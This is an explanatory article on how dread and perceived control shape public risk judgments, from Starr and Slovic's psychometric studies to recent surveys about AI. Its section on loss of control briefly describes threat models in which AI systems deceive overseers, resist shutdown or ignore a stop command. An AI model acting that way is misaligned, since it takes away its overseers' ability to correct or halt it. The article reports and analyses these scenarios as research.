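# How dread and perceived loss of control shape public judgments of AI risk

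## What risk researchers and AI researchers mean by control

Risk perception is people's judgment of how dangerous an activity or technology is. Psychologists began to measure it systematically in the 1970s. They found that people judge a technology less by its expected death toll than by how dreadful, uncontrollable and unfamiliar it seems. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often talk of losing control of it, and researchers who study its dangers use "loss of control" for a particular scenario. The two groups differ considerably in what they mean by both risk and control.

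Engineers and insurers usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. AI researchers mostly start from the same idea. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A dam with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a collapse that would kill 1,000 people has an expected toll of one death a year, the same as a mountain path where one walker dies every year. But a family living below the dam may consider it much riskier than the path without making any mistake in arithmetic. Nobody asked them before building the dam, they can do nothing on the day it fails, and its collapse would destroy their whole town at once.

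Some analysts have proposed counting the social cost of an accident that kills N people as N raised to a power α, usually with α above 1. At α = 1.5, one accident with 100 deaths weighs as much as 1,000 accidents with one death each. The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, who describe these proposals in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, doubted that any simple function of the death count could measure social cost, because it leaves out how well people think they understand the hazard.

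### How safe is safe enough?

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr asked how much risk a society finds acceptable, and looked for the answer in accident statistics rather than opinions. He reasoned that a society arrives by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so the deaths it already tolerates show what it finds acceptable. This method is called revealed preference. Starr estimated the benefit and the risk of death for several activities, plotted one against the other, and drew separate curves for voluntary activities, such as skiing, and involuntary exposures, such as the hazards of electric power. From the gap between the curves, he concluded that the public will accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity than from an involuntary one with the same benefit. He also concluded that acceptable risk grows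 with about the cube of the benefit, so people will accept about eight times the risk from an activity that is twice as beneficial.

The famous figure of 1,000 is not robust. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted Starr's data by computer and found that voluntary risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit and involuntary risk with roughly the sixth. The ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk would be constant only if the exponents were equal. With these exponents, it shrinks about twentyfold each time the benefit doubles, and the curves eventually cross. The involuntary curve also rested on only four points. One of them, natural hazards, had no benefit figure, so its place on the benefit axis was arbitrary. For another, electric power, Starr assumed a benefit of about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen could justify $100 by a different and equally reasonable method.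 They judged any fixed ratio speculative, but added that Starr had properly qualified his results and that later users had dropped the qualifications.

The weaker claim that choice matters still stands, but it contains two ideas. Otway and Cohen describe voluntary risk-taking as a mixture of personal control over the outcome and the possibility of avoiding exposure. Driving can involve one without the other. Starr's involuntary curve included motor vehicles, yet a 1985 article, *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, lists driving beside skiing and smoking among the activities over which people have control. Both classifications are defensible, because a commuter may have no other way of getting to work but still control the car.

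The questionnaire studies that Slovic and colleagues review cast doubt on Starr's underlying assumption that existing risk levels show what people accept. Respondents tended to consider current risks unacceptably high for most activities. They tolerated more risk where they saw large benefits, as Starr had claimed, but voluntariness was only one of the qualities that seemed to matter to them, alongside familiarity, control, fairness, the potential for catastrophe and how much anyone knows about the hazard.

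### How experts and the public ranked 30 hazards

The best-known of these direct comparisons is *Rating the Risks*, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1979. They asked four groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies: members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), students, members of the Active Club (a community service organisation) and risk experts. Each person ordered the items from least to most risky, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged twenty times as risky as the lowest. The researchers urged participants to cross-check and adjust their scores until they believed them.

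The lay groups agreed on much of the list. All three thought motorcycles and handguns very risky, and vaccinations and power mowers fairly safe. Participants disagreed about nuclear power. The League members and the students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while the Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. The experts saw more danger than the lay groups did in surgery, swimming, X-rays and ordinary electric power.

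To explain the rankings, the researchers collected technical estimates of annual deaths for the 25 hazards that had them. The experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that they seemed to take "risk" to mean annual fatalities. Lay people's scores followed them only moderately. But when lay people are asked for annual fatalities instead of "risk", they give figures somewhat like the technical estimates. Ignorance of the death tolls therefore explains little of the difference, and lay people were judging something other than annual fatalities when they rated risk.

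The League members and the experts disagreed about how bad a nuclear accident could be, as well as about what "risk" means. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the official American analysis of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year with 100 reactors running. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because "prompt" deaths exclude cancers that appear years later, but that omission alone hardly explains such a large gap.

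One further result tends to drop out of retellings. All four groups also rated the 30 hazards on nine qualities, and here the experts' average ratings looked much like everyone else's. On these scales nuclear power came out as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable, catastrophic and dreaded. The experts, in other words, recognised the qualities that alarmed the public, but their risk scores bore no relation to any of the nine. The lay scores did, above all to dread and to the chance that a mishap would prove fatal. (A statistical method, factor analysis, later condensed such ratings into a few dimensions, with dread the most important.)

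### Four kinds of control

Across the 30 hazards, people who rated a risk as voluntary usually also rated it as controllable and well known. This pattern helps researchers predict opinion, but it makes control look like a single thing. The word "uncontrollable" on a rating scale does not specify who lacks control or over what.

The most familiar kind of control is personal control, a person's power to avoid or limit a harm. An airline passenger has almost none once the cabin door closes. She depends on institutional control, the power of airlines, air traffic controllers and safety inspectors to prevent a crash. A hiker on a remote ridge has personal control but little institutional control. He can turn back when clouds build up, but no agency supervises the route and none could reach him quickly.

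Beliefs about either kind of control can be wrong. Perceived control is psychologists' term for a person's belief about whether they, or anyone, can prevent or limit a harm. Slovic notes in the 1985 article that most people think they are better than average drivers, and calls such confidence dangerous. Feeling in control can therefore increase a risk even as it makes the risk seem smaller.

AI introduces another kind of control, which is what engineers usually mean by the word. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including adjusting or halting it when it acts in unwanted ways. This is operator control, a relation between a machine and the people running it. Someone whose chatbot keeps ignoring a plain instruction while drafting a letter lacks a little operator control but keeps all her personal control, because she can close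 the window and write the letter herself.

A person can have operator control of a system without having power over how it is used. A clerk who runs her employer's shift-scheduling software can alter or stop the program at any moment, but she may have no say in whether the firm uses it to cut her colleagues' hours. Slovic and colleagues report that Otway and Thomas, two early critics of risk perception research, saw a hidden agenda in debates about risk: the legitimacy of the institutions that make decisions (whether their decisions rightfully bind the people affected) and the fair distribution of hazards and benefits. Slovic and colleagues called this a cynical view of their research. They answered that knowing how people think about risk is useful to policy even if it cannot resolve every question, and that such research can challenge political assumptions as well as reinforce them. The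 objection still has force for AI, because people who complain about control may be objecting to a company.

### Loss of control in AI safety

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Concern about control dates to the early decades of computing, when Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised it. The nearest thing the field has to a consensus document is the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 experts. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems run outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or never. The report's glossary has a slightly looser wording, "no clear path to regaining control", but neither definition covers a system that misbehaves while people can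 still readily control it.

Other sources define loss of control differently. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents an earlier edition's definition alongside the one in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which depends on whether people can still reliably direct, change or switch off a model. Suppose that a company's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, ignores a stop command for an afternoon until an engineer unplugs the server. People lost the reliable ability to shut it down, which arguably meets the European definition, but they regained it easily, so the episode falls well short of Bengio's. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) deliberately adopts the narrow definition, arguing that catastrophic cases need a different and more urgent response than lesser ones.

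The definitions also differ on whether the AI has to do anything for control to be lost. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them. In passive loss of control, people give up control by relying on AI for too many decisions. The systems can still be switched off, but hospitals and banks depend on them too heavily to do so. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both, and adds that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

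Researchers need a threat model to judge how likely any of this is. A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. For active loss of control, Bengio and colleagues name three conditions. The systems must have the necessary capabilities, including deceiving their overseers, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown. They must have a propensity to use those capabilities against human control. And people must deploy them where they have, or can gain, the access to do damage. A customer service chatbot, for example, lacks opportunities that a system with broad access to a cloud computing service has. *The Singapore Consensus*, published in August 2026, cites evidence that today's systems use limited forms of such capabilities in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about components, not as a sign that current systems could cause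 a full loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and Bengio and colleagues count the shortage of detailed threat models among the main gaps in the evidence.

The propensity could come from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one the researchers intended. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. It can lead to loss of control if someone instructs a system to escape human control, but most misuse depends on operator control. A fraudster who uses AI to write persuasive scam letters has a system that does what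 he wants. Better methods of steering AI would make a misaligned system safer, but he could still commit fraud just as easily.

A survey respondent who fears that AI is "getting out of control" could mean any of these things. If she means that her employer introduced it without asking her, her fear is good evidence about who holds power at work but hardly any evidence about whether engineers can shut a system down. If she means that governments cannot restrain AI companies, and she is right, her fear bears on the researchers' scenario, because unrestrained companies can more easily put risky systems where they have the access to do damage. Anyone who cites public fear in support of the researchers' warnings, or dismisses it as a misunderstanding of them, is therefore making an assumption about whether fear of losing one kind of control is evidence about any other kind. Few surveys include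 that question.

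## How hazard ratings yield a measure of dread

In the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many scales, and researchers use statistics to find the few dimensions behind the ratings. The word "uncontrollable" entered research on public fear as an endpoint of one such scale. The most influential dimension, dread risk, groups hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfairly distributed. The ratings are compatible with the idea that people dread a technology because nobody seems able to control it, but they cannot establish this, and a few of them suggest otherwise.

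### From ratings to a map

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published the founding study in 1978. They asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, the same ones that *Rating the Risks* used a year later. Some participants judged how much each item benefits society, and others judged its risk of death. Everyone then rated all 30 on nine seven-point scales.

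Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with closely matching wording. Their participants rated whether people take on a risk voluntarily, whether it kills immediately or later, how precisely the people exposed to it know the risk, how precisely scientists know it, and whether it is new or old. They also rated whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

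The wording of the other two scales, control and dread, affects what they measure. On the control scale, respondents rated how far "you" could avoid death or serious injury by personal skill or diligence, so the ratings measured personal control and left out anything regulators or engineers might do. On the dread scale, they rated whether people have learned to live with a risk and can think about it fairly calmly, or dread it at a gut level. Because this question was about people in general, a respondent who felt calm herself could still give nuclear power a 7.

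Each participant rated 30 hazards on nine scales. Averaging the ratings across participants gives a table with one row per hazard and one column per scale. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's table, nuclear power averages 5.28 on dread and 2.19 on controllability, while bicycles average 1.61 and 5.42. The next step is to correlate the columns. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Controllability and dread correlate at −0.70, because most of the 30 hazards follow the same pattern as nuclear power and bicycles, with less controllable hazards rated higher on dread.

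Factor analysis condenses the 36 correlations among the nine scales. It first finds the weighted sum of the scales, called a factor, that captures as much of the variation among the hazards as possible. It then finds a second factor, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. A scale's correlation with a factor is its loading, and the square of the loading is the share of that scale's variation that the factor explains. Each hazard gets a score on both factors, and the two scores serve as its coordinates on a map. Researchers name each factor based on which scales load heavily on it.

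In the 1978 study by Fischhoff and colleagues, the first factor accounted for 59 percent of the variation in the nine scales and the second for 21 percent. They named the factors "technological risk" and "severity", which later papers renamed unknown risk and dread risk. Unknown risk describes hazards that people see as new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood.

The best-known map came from a larger survey, in which 175 people rated 90 hazards on 18 characteristics. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), published in *Science*, plots 81 hazards. An earlier version of the map, in the review by Slovic and colleagues, lists the scales that make up each axis. The dread axis has eleven: uncontrollable, dreaded, globally catastrophic, fatal, inequitable, catastrophic, dangerous to future generations, hard to reduce, increasing, involuntary, and "affects me". The unknown axis has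 five: unobservable, unknown to the people exposed, delayed, new, and unknown to science.

Radioactive waste, nuclear reactors and DNA technology scored high on both the dread and unknown axes. Nerve gas and dams scored high on dread, but people considered their risks well understood. Microwave ovens and water chlorination scored high only on the unknown axis, and bicycles and power mowers scored low on both.

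A hazard's score on the dread axis predicted lay opinion well. People judged hazards with higher scores to be riskier, and wanted their risks reduced more and regulated more strictly. The pattern also held when Slovic and colleagues made the list of hazards more specific, for example by splitting nuclear power into uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed to the risk.

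### Control as an ingredient of dread

The dread score includes the "uncontrollable" scale, so a hazard that people consider uncontrollable automatically gets a higher dread score. Similarly, if a school averages maths and physics marks into a science grade, a higher maths mark raises the grade, but this does not show that learning maths makes pupils better at physics. The map therefore cannot show that lack of control causes dread. People who already dread a hazard may be more likely to call it uncontrollable, or the prospect of mass death may raise both ratings.

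Control did not originally load mainly on the dread factor. Fox-Glassman and Weber compare the original loadings with their own, which come from ratings they collected in 2013. In the table below, a positive loading means that the quality in the first column goes with a high score on the factor.

| Scale | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
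| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The squared loadings show that the unknown factor accounted for 69 percent of the variation in controllability in 1978, and the dread factor for 6 percent. In 2013 the unknown factor accounted for 12 percent and the dread factor for 77 percent. Although controllability moved from one factor to the other, its correlation with the dread scale barely changed. The approximate correlation for 1978, found by multiplying the two scales' loadings on each factor and adding the products, is −0.70, the same as the correlation in 2013.

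The change was in how dread related to knowledge. In 1978 people tended to dread hazards that seemed unknown to those exposed (the loadings imply a correlation of about 0.36), but by 2013 that tendency had disappeared (−0.19). The factors summarize the correlations among all the scales, so a scale can move from one factor to the other because the scales it correlates with have moved.

The link between control and perceived risk is much weaker than the link between control and dread. When Slovic and colleagues reanalysed ratings of 30 hazards by 95 lay people, perceived risk correlated with dread at 0.68 and with the likelihood of death in a mishap at 0.71, but with controllability at only −0.07. Handguns help explain the weak correlation, because Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave them the highest risk score of all 30 items but placed them on the controllable side of the scale, along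 with smoking and motorcycles. With the other eight scales held constant, more controllable hazards even tended to be rated as riskier. That estimate is shaky, because it comes from 30 hazards and nine scales that overlap heavily. Still, there is no sign in either data set that a lack of personal control, taken alone, makes a hazard seem riskier.

The larger survey behind the 1987 map may have measured something else under the name "control". According to *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993), respondents were asked whether proper action could reduce the likelihood or number of deaths. That wording covers institutional as well as personal control, but a map shows both simply as "controllable" or "uncontrollable".

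Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that dread differs from perceived risk. They reanalysed the average ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities from the same survey. Hazards with more expected deaths had clearly higher risk ratings but barely higher dread ratings. Hazards that gave people pleasure scored lower on both, so respondents apparently subtracted some of the benefit even when asked only about risk. When Gregory and Mendelsohn collapsed the seven-point scales into three steps and grouped the death estimates in the same way, expected deaths did predict dread, although much less than they predicted perceived risk. Their conclusion that expected deaths do not explain dread at all is therefore too strong.

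Another limitation is that respondents can rate only the qualities that researchers list. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey with open-ended questions in which nobody mentioned future generations, although people express concern about them when given a scale for it. In another study, people judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, even though its ratings on the standard scales were very different. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there is "no universal cognitive map".

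To test whether control matters in its own right, researchers would have to vary it and hold everything else constant. Slovic and colleagues suggested doing this with invented hazards. A respondent might judge two technologies that have the same death toll, novelty and benefits and differ only in whether their users can shut them down. Some combinations of qualities do not exist in reality, and people may find abstract profiles hard to judge, but this design could separate the effect of control from the effects of the qualities that usually accompany it.

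### Averages and individuals

All the correlations so far compare average ratings of different hazards. They explain, for example, why people in general fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but not why one person fears nuclear power and her neighbour does not.

For each of 30 hazards, Slovic and colleagues tested whether those of their 95 respondents who rated it as more dreadful also rated it as riskier. The average correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.68 across hazards. For nuclear power it was 0.24 and for bicycles 0.07. They offered three reasons for the low correlations. People make careless mistakes, which averaging removes. They also use scales differently, so one person's 7 may express no more alarm than another's 5. And if nearly everyone gives nuclear power a high dread rating, the scale cannot distinguish those who consider it risky from those who do not.

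In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg wrote that the psychometric model explains only around 20 percent of the variance in individual ratings before averaging. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* gives a figure of perhaps 15 percent for people's tolerance of a risk or their demand to reduce it. An earlier critique, *A discussion of the limitations of the psychometric and cultural theory approaches*, attributes the model's apparent success to a "statistical illusion" created by using mean values. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) argues that replication does not validate the model, because almost all the studies used the same misleading method.

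A worked example shows how both sides can be reading their numbers correctly. Suppose that many people rate many hazards for dread and for risk. On each scale, 20 percent of the variance in single ratings reflects real differences between hazards, and the other 80 percent comes from differences between raters and from careless answers. Suppose also that the hazards' true dread and true risk correlate at 0.9, and that the errors are independent: one person's error is unrelated to anyone else's, and her error on dread is unrelated to her error on risk. The correlation between single ratings is then the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the two shares:

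0.9 × √(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.18

Averaging 100 raters leaves the real differences intact but divides the error variance by 100. The share of real differences rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/100), or about 0.96, and the correlation between the averages is:

0.9 × √(0.96 × 0.96) ≈ 0.87

The same ratings thus yield a correlation of 0.18 or 0.87, and dread "explains" either 3 percent or 75 percent of the variance in perceived risk. The higher correlation is close to the true value of 0.9 for hazards, but it is misleading when used to describe people. Even perfect knowledge of how the public ranks the hazards could account for only 20 percent of the variance in single ratings.

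The example simplifies by treating every departure from the average as error. If that were true, people who dread nuclear power more than average would be no more likely to consider it risky, and the correlation between dread and perceived risk within a single hazard would be zero. Slovic and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19, so individual differences in dread are weakly related to differences in perceived risk.

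Some ratings plainly differ from the average because people hold different opinions. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, surveyed people in Norfolk, England, about 13 risks. Asked about accidents in the home, 41 people considered the risk voluntary and 38 considered it involuntary. The average fell exactly in the middle of the scale and represented neither group. Respondents also interpreted the same question differently. In focus groups, some said that people don't worry about what they don't know, while others suspected that governments and companies were hiding risks from the public. Both ideas affected how people rated the knowledge that those exposed to a risk have of it.

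Marris and colleagues then analysed 131 people's answers both as group averages and person by person. In the averages, the risks that people considered more unfair were also the ones they found more unacceptable, with a correlation of 0.78. Among individuals, the link held for only four of the 13 risks. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group averages the ecological fallacy. For every risk except war, the nine characteristics together explained at least 14 percent of the variance in individuals' ratings. The highest figure was 50 percent, for how unacceptable people found ozone depletion. A German study of 408 people and 30 risks, which Marris and colleagues cite, found between 21 and 57 percent. Sjöberg's 20 percent is near the bottom of the range in these two studies.

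Defenders of the paradigm replied that most of its critics had made two changes at once, by no longer averaging ratings across respondents and by comparing people instead of hazards. Researchers can make the first change without the second, for example by checking whether a single respondent gives higher risk ratings to the hazards she finds more dreadful. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* separates the two changes in a study of residents of Santiago, Chile, and reports that each reduced the explanatory power of the scales by a similar amount. A follow-up, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), reports that the classic factors explain individual participants' judgments better than researchers had thought.

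The reply answers part of Sjöberg's objection, since much of the drop comes from asking a different question. But the scales explain less even when the question stays the same. Sjöberg also proposed an alternative model with three explanatory variables: a person's attitude to the technology, general sensitivity to risk, and specific fear. Sjöberg reported that it explained well over 30 to 40 percent of the variance. Part of this advantage may arise simply because disliking and fearing a technology are already close to considering it risky.

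The dispute limits what researchers can conclude from AI's average dread rating. If AI scores higher on dread than most technologies, that helps explain why the public as a whole considers it risky, but it hardly helps predict which people will want it regulated.

### Repeating the study after 35 years

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 75 after attention checks. Their results matched much of the original pattern. The rank order of the 30 hazards by perceived risk correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 order, and two factors again captured most of the variation in the nine scales, 84 percent compared with 80 percent in the original study. Nuclear power remained highly dreaded but fell to tenth place on the unknown factor, where it had once stood far from almost every other hazard. Fox-Glassman and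 Weber warn that both samples are too small to compare the two maps statistically.

In the repeat, higher dread scores went with higher perceived risk, but higher unknown scores went with lower perceived risk, by about the same amount. This complicates the common summary that people fear whatever is dreaded and unknown. Participants saw food colouring as unfamiliar and harmless, and smoking and handguns as familiar and deadly. But among hazards with similar ratings on the other scales, newer ones seemed riskier, so the result need not mean that novelty reassures people.

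One result did not replicate at all. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions for the risks they considered greater, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too low to distinguish from chance. If the later result is right, a high risk rating no longer implies a demand for action. However, participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be about 12 times safer on average, but considered the current risk of smoking acceptable. This pattern is odd enough that an error in the data seems possible, and the result needs another repeat before anyone relies on it.

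### A thousand risks

Thirty or even 90 hazards are a small and somewhat arbitrary sample of what people might fear. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which are ratings of 1,004 risks. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky the items are, and another group of 2,360 rated them on the nine classic scales. Each person saw only a fraction of the list, so each item received about 150 ratings of riskiness and about 47 on each scale.

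The averages are very stable, with a reliability of 0.995 for risk and 0.95 for the scales, but individual raters can still disagree a lot. Under the assumptions of the worked example above, a reliability of 0.95 from 47 raters means that differences between risks account for only about 29 percent of the variance in a single rating.

The two-factor map is less clear with so many risks. Two components still captured almost 80 percent of the variation in the scales, but the first accounted for most of that, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first component correlated with perceived risk at 0.82 and resembled dread. The second did not match unknown risk well, because newness and lack of knowledge were related at least as strongly to the first. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the division into dread and unknown risk may be too simple.

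They mainly asked whether a computer could predict perceived risk without asking people to rate anything on the nine scales. They used embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. Most embeddings derive these numbers from which words appear near each other in huge collections of text. One of theirs instead used free associations, the words that people say come to mind when they see another word. The researchers trained each model on part of the list and tested its predictions on risks left out of the training.

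The nine scales explained 81.8 percent of the variance in average perceived risk, more than any single embedding. The free-association embedding explained 74.9 percent and the best text embedding about 72 percent. A pair that combined text with free associations explained 79.4 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the scales. Adding the free-association embedding to the nine scales raised the figure to 91.0 percent, so ordinary language contains information about perceived risk that the scales do not. Further analysis suggested that this information concerns emotional tone and how common or familiar a word is.

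Embeddings can also score words that nobody has rated, which makes them useful for tracking risk in the news. But they do not settle Sjöberg's objection, because Hussain and colleagues predicted only averages. Like the original map, embeddings cannot show what causes dread. Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 risks, and participants rated it before the public launch of ChatGPT.

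## Where AI falls on the risk perception scales

Two of the studies that rated AI as a hazard, the Basel Risk Norms and a 2025 survey of Italian workers, asked directly about dread and controllability. A much more detailed German survey asked about risk and benefit, and other researchers measured related ideas such as threat, autonomy and powerlessness. People in these studies found AI unfamiliar but only moderately dreadful, and they felt more threatened by AI that makes decisions than by AI that gives advice. It is much less clear whether they think anyone can control AI, because the studies measured different kinds of control or didn't specify which kind.

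### Dread and unknown risk

For the Basel Risk Norms, Hussain and colleagues asked participants whether each risk is controllable "for the individual exposed to the risk", so their control scale measured personal control. AI was listed without a description, so one participant could picture a spam filter and another an armed robot. Hussain and colleagues did not analyse AI separately from the other risks. Because the ratings predate ChatGPT, AI's scores are useful mainly as a baseline for later surveys.

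Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology. The workers rated seven digital hazards: malware, phishing, identity theft, the theft of passwords and bank details, sharing information on social media, internet browsing, and generative AI. The questionnaire defined generative AI as AI that produces original content such as text, images or video, and gave ChatGPT as an example.

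The workers first rated how risky each hazard is, from 1 to 7. Five other scales made up the dread score: whether the harmful effects are controllable, whether few or many people are exposed, whether the risk is common or terrifying, whether it is fatal, and whether people take it on voluntarily. Four more made up the unknown score: whether the effects are delayed, whether the risk is new, whether workers know the risk, and whether experts do.

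Generative AI stood out as unknown. Its average unknown score was 4.50, and the next highest, for sharing information on social media, was only 3.56. Carbone and colleagues also sorted the workers into four groups with similar ratings, and generative AI was the least known hazard in all four, including a group in which 78 percent worked in IT. (The groups overlap heavily. On a measure of separation that reaches 1 for perfectly distinct groups, they scored 0.10.)

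Generative AI's dread score was 4.39, just above the midpoint of the scale and below the scores for malware and both kinds of theft. On the study's map, AI falls in the quadrant for high dread and high unknown risk, where nuclear reactors also fall on the 1987 map. But the Italian survey included no physical hazard for comparison, so it cannot show that people dread AI as much as they dread reactors.

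Workers also rated generative AI as much less risky than most items on the list. Its average riskiness was 3.94, compared with 6.27 for malware, and only internet browsing scored lower. One reason may be that the list mixes attacks such as malware and phishing, which are harmful by definition, with ordinary activities that people choose because they get something out of them. Browsing, posting and using chatbots had the three lowest riskiness scores.

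Workers who gave generative AI higher dread scores also tended to consider it riskier. The correlation was 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards and well above the average of 0.19 that Slovic and colleagues found among individuals. Part of the difference probably comes from better measurement, since averaging five questions into one dread score removes some of the error from careless answers. The unknown score had almost no relation to perceived risk (−0.05). Unfamiliarity distinguishes AI from the other hazards in this survey more than anything else does, but it does not explain why some workers considered AI riskier than others did.

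The dread score is of little use for studying control because it combines controllability with four other qualities. A moderate score could mean that workers considered AI uncontrollable but rarely fatal, or fairly controllable but widespread. The control question also did not specify who would control the AI, so a worker could have had in mind her own caution, her employer's rules or the engineers who built the system.

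### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

A single rating of AI may hide large differences between its many uses. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or become within ten years. They recruited 1,100 people through an online panel, with a mix of ages, education and employment meant to represent the German population. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements, giving about 230 ratings per statement.

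Participants rated each statement on six-point scales: whether it will happen, whether it is low-risk or high-risk, whether it is useful or useless, and whether it is positive or negative overall. A fifth scale, for harm to society, correlated with the risk scale at 0.93, so Brauner and colleagues dropped it. They converted the averages to a range from −100 to +100. The table gives a selection.

| Within ten years, AI … | Expected | Risk | Useful | Positive |
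|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| determines warfare | 24 | 66 | −23 | −51 |
| administers justice | −29 | 65 | −26 | −43 |
| escapes human control | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| drives cars independently | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
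| threatens my private future | −16 | 14 | −16 | −26 |
| supports me as a helper | 39 | 2 | 29 | 18 |
| creates valuable works of art | 15 | −11 | −38 | −16 |

The average risk rating was 35, and only three of the 71 scenarios fell below the midpoint: AI that is humorous, AI that creates valuable art, and AI that talks with elderly people in care. But the average depends on which scenarios the researchers chose, and many were plainly unpleasant. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 119 academic AI experts generally saw less risk in the same scenarios. Neither group rated any other technology, so the survey cannot show whether people consider AI riskier than, say, nuclear power.

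The survey also did not include a dread scale or a controllability scale. One of the 71 scenarios that participants rated was "AI can no longer be controlled by humans", which ranked eighth for risk. It describes operators losing control but does not specify whether people could regain it. Participants never rated how controllable the other 70 scenarios are, so researchers cannot use the survey to test whether less controllable uses of AI seem riskier. The same limit applies to other work that concentrates on risk and benefit, such as Gabbiadini (2024), which measured the social risk and social value that people see in AI.

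The surveillance scenario concerns a different kind of control, the power over how people use AI. A system that supervises private life may do exactly what its operators want while the people it watches have no say. Participants rated this scenario as somewhat riskier than AI that humans cannot control at all.

At the end, participants chose the most important aim for governing AI from a list. The most common choice, at 45 percent, was human control and supervision of AI's use and development, while 13 percent chose transparency. Human control is a broad option, and participants could have chosen it because they wanted engineers to keep an off switch or because they wanted regulators to inspect companies.

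### Why extinction scored lower than surveillance

Taken literally, the risk ratings rank AI supervising people's private lives (67) as riskier than AI that escapes human control (57), and both as riskier than AI destroying humanity (42). Twenty-seven of the 71 scenarios scored higher than human extinction. Sampling error probably does not explain this ranking. With about 230 ratings per scenario, each average has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 15-point gap between extinction and uncontrollable AI is nearly three times its standard error. The 10-point gap between uncontrollable AI and surveillance is less certain.

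A more plausible explanation is that the word "risk" combines likelihood with severity. A participant who used the word this way, roughly as engineers do, could consider extinction the worst outcome on the list and still give it a moderate rating because she did not expect it. The order of the expectation ratings fits this explanation, with surveillance at 56, uncontrollable AI at 18 and extinction at −20.

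Across all 71 scenarios, however, risk and expectation correlated at only 0.15, which is too low to distinguish from chance. Participants doubted that AI would administer justice but rated that scenario among the riskiest. They expected self-driving cars more than any other scenario and gave them an average risk rating.

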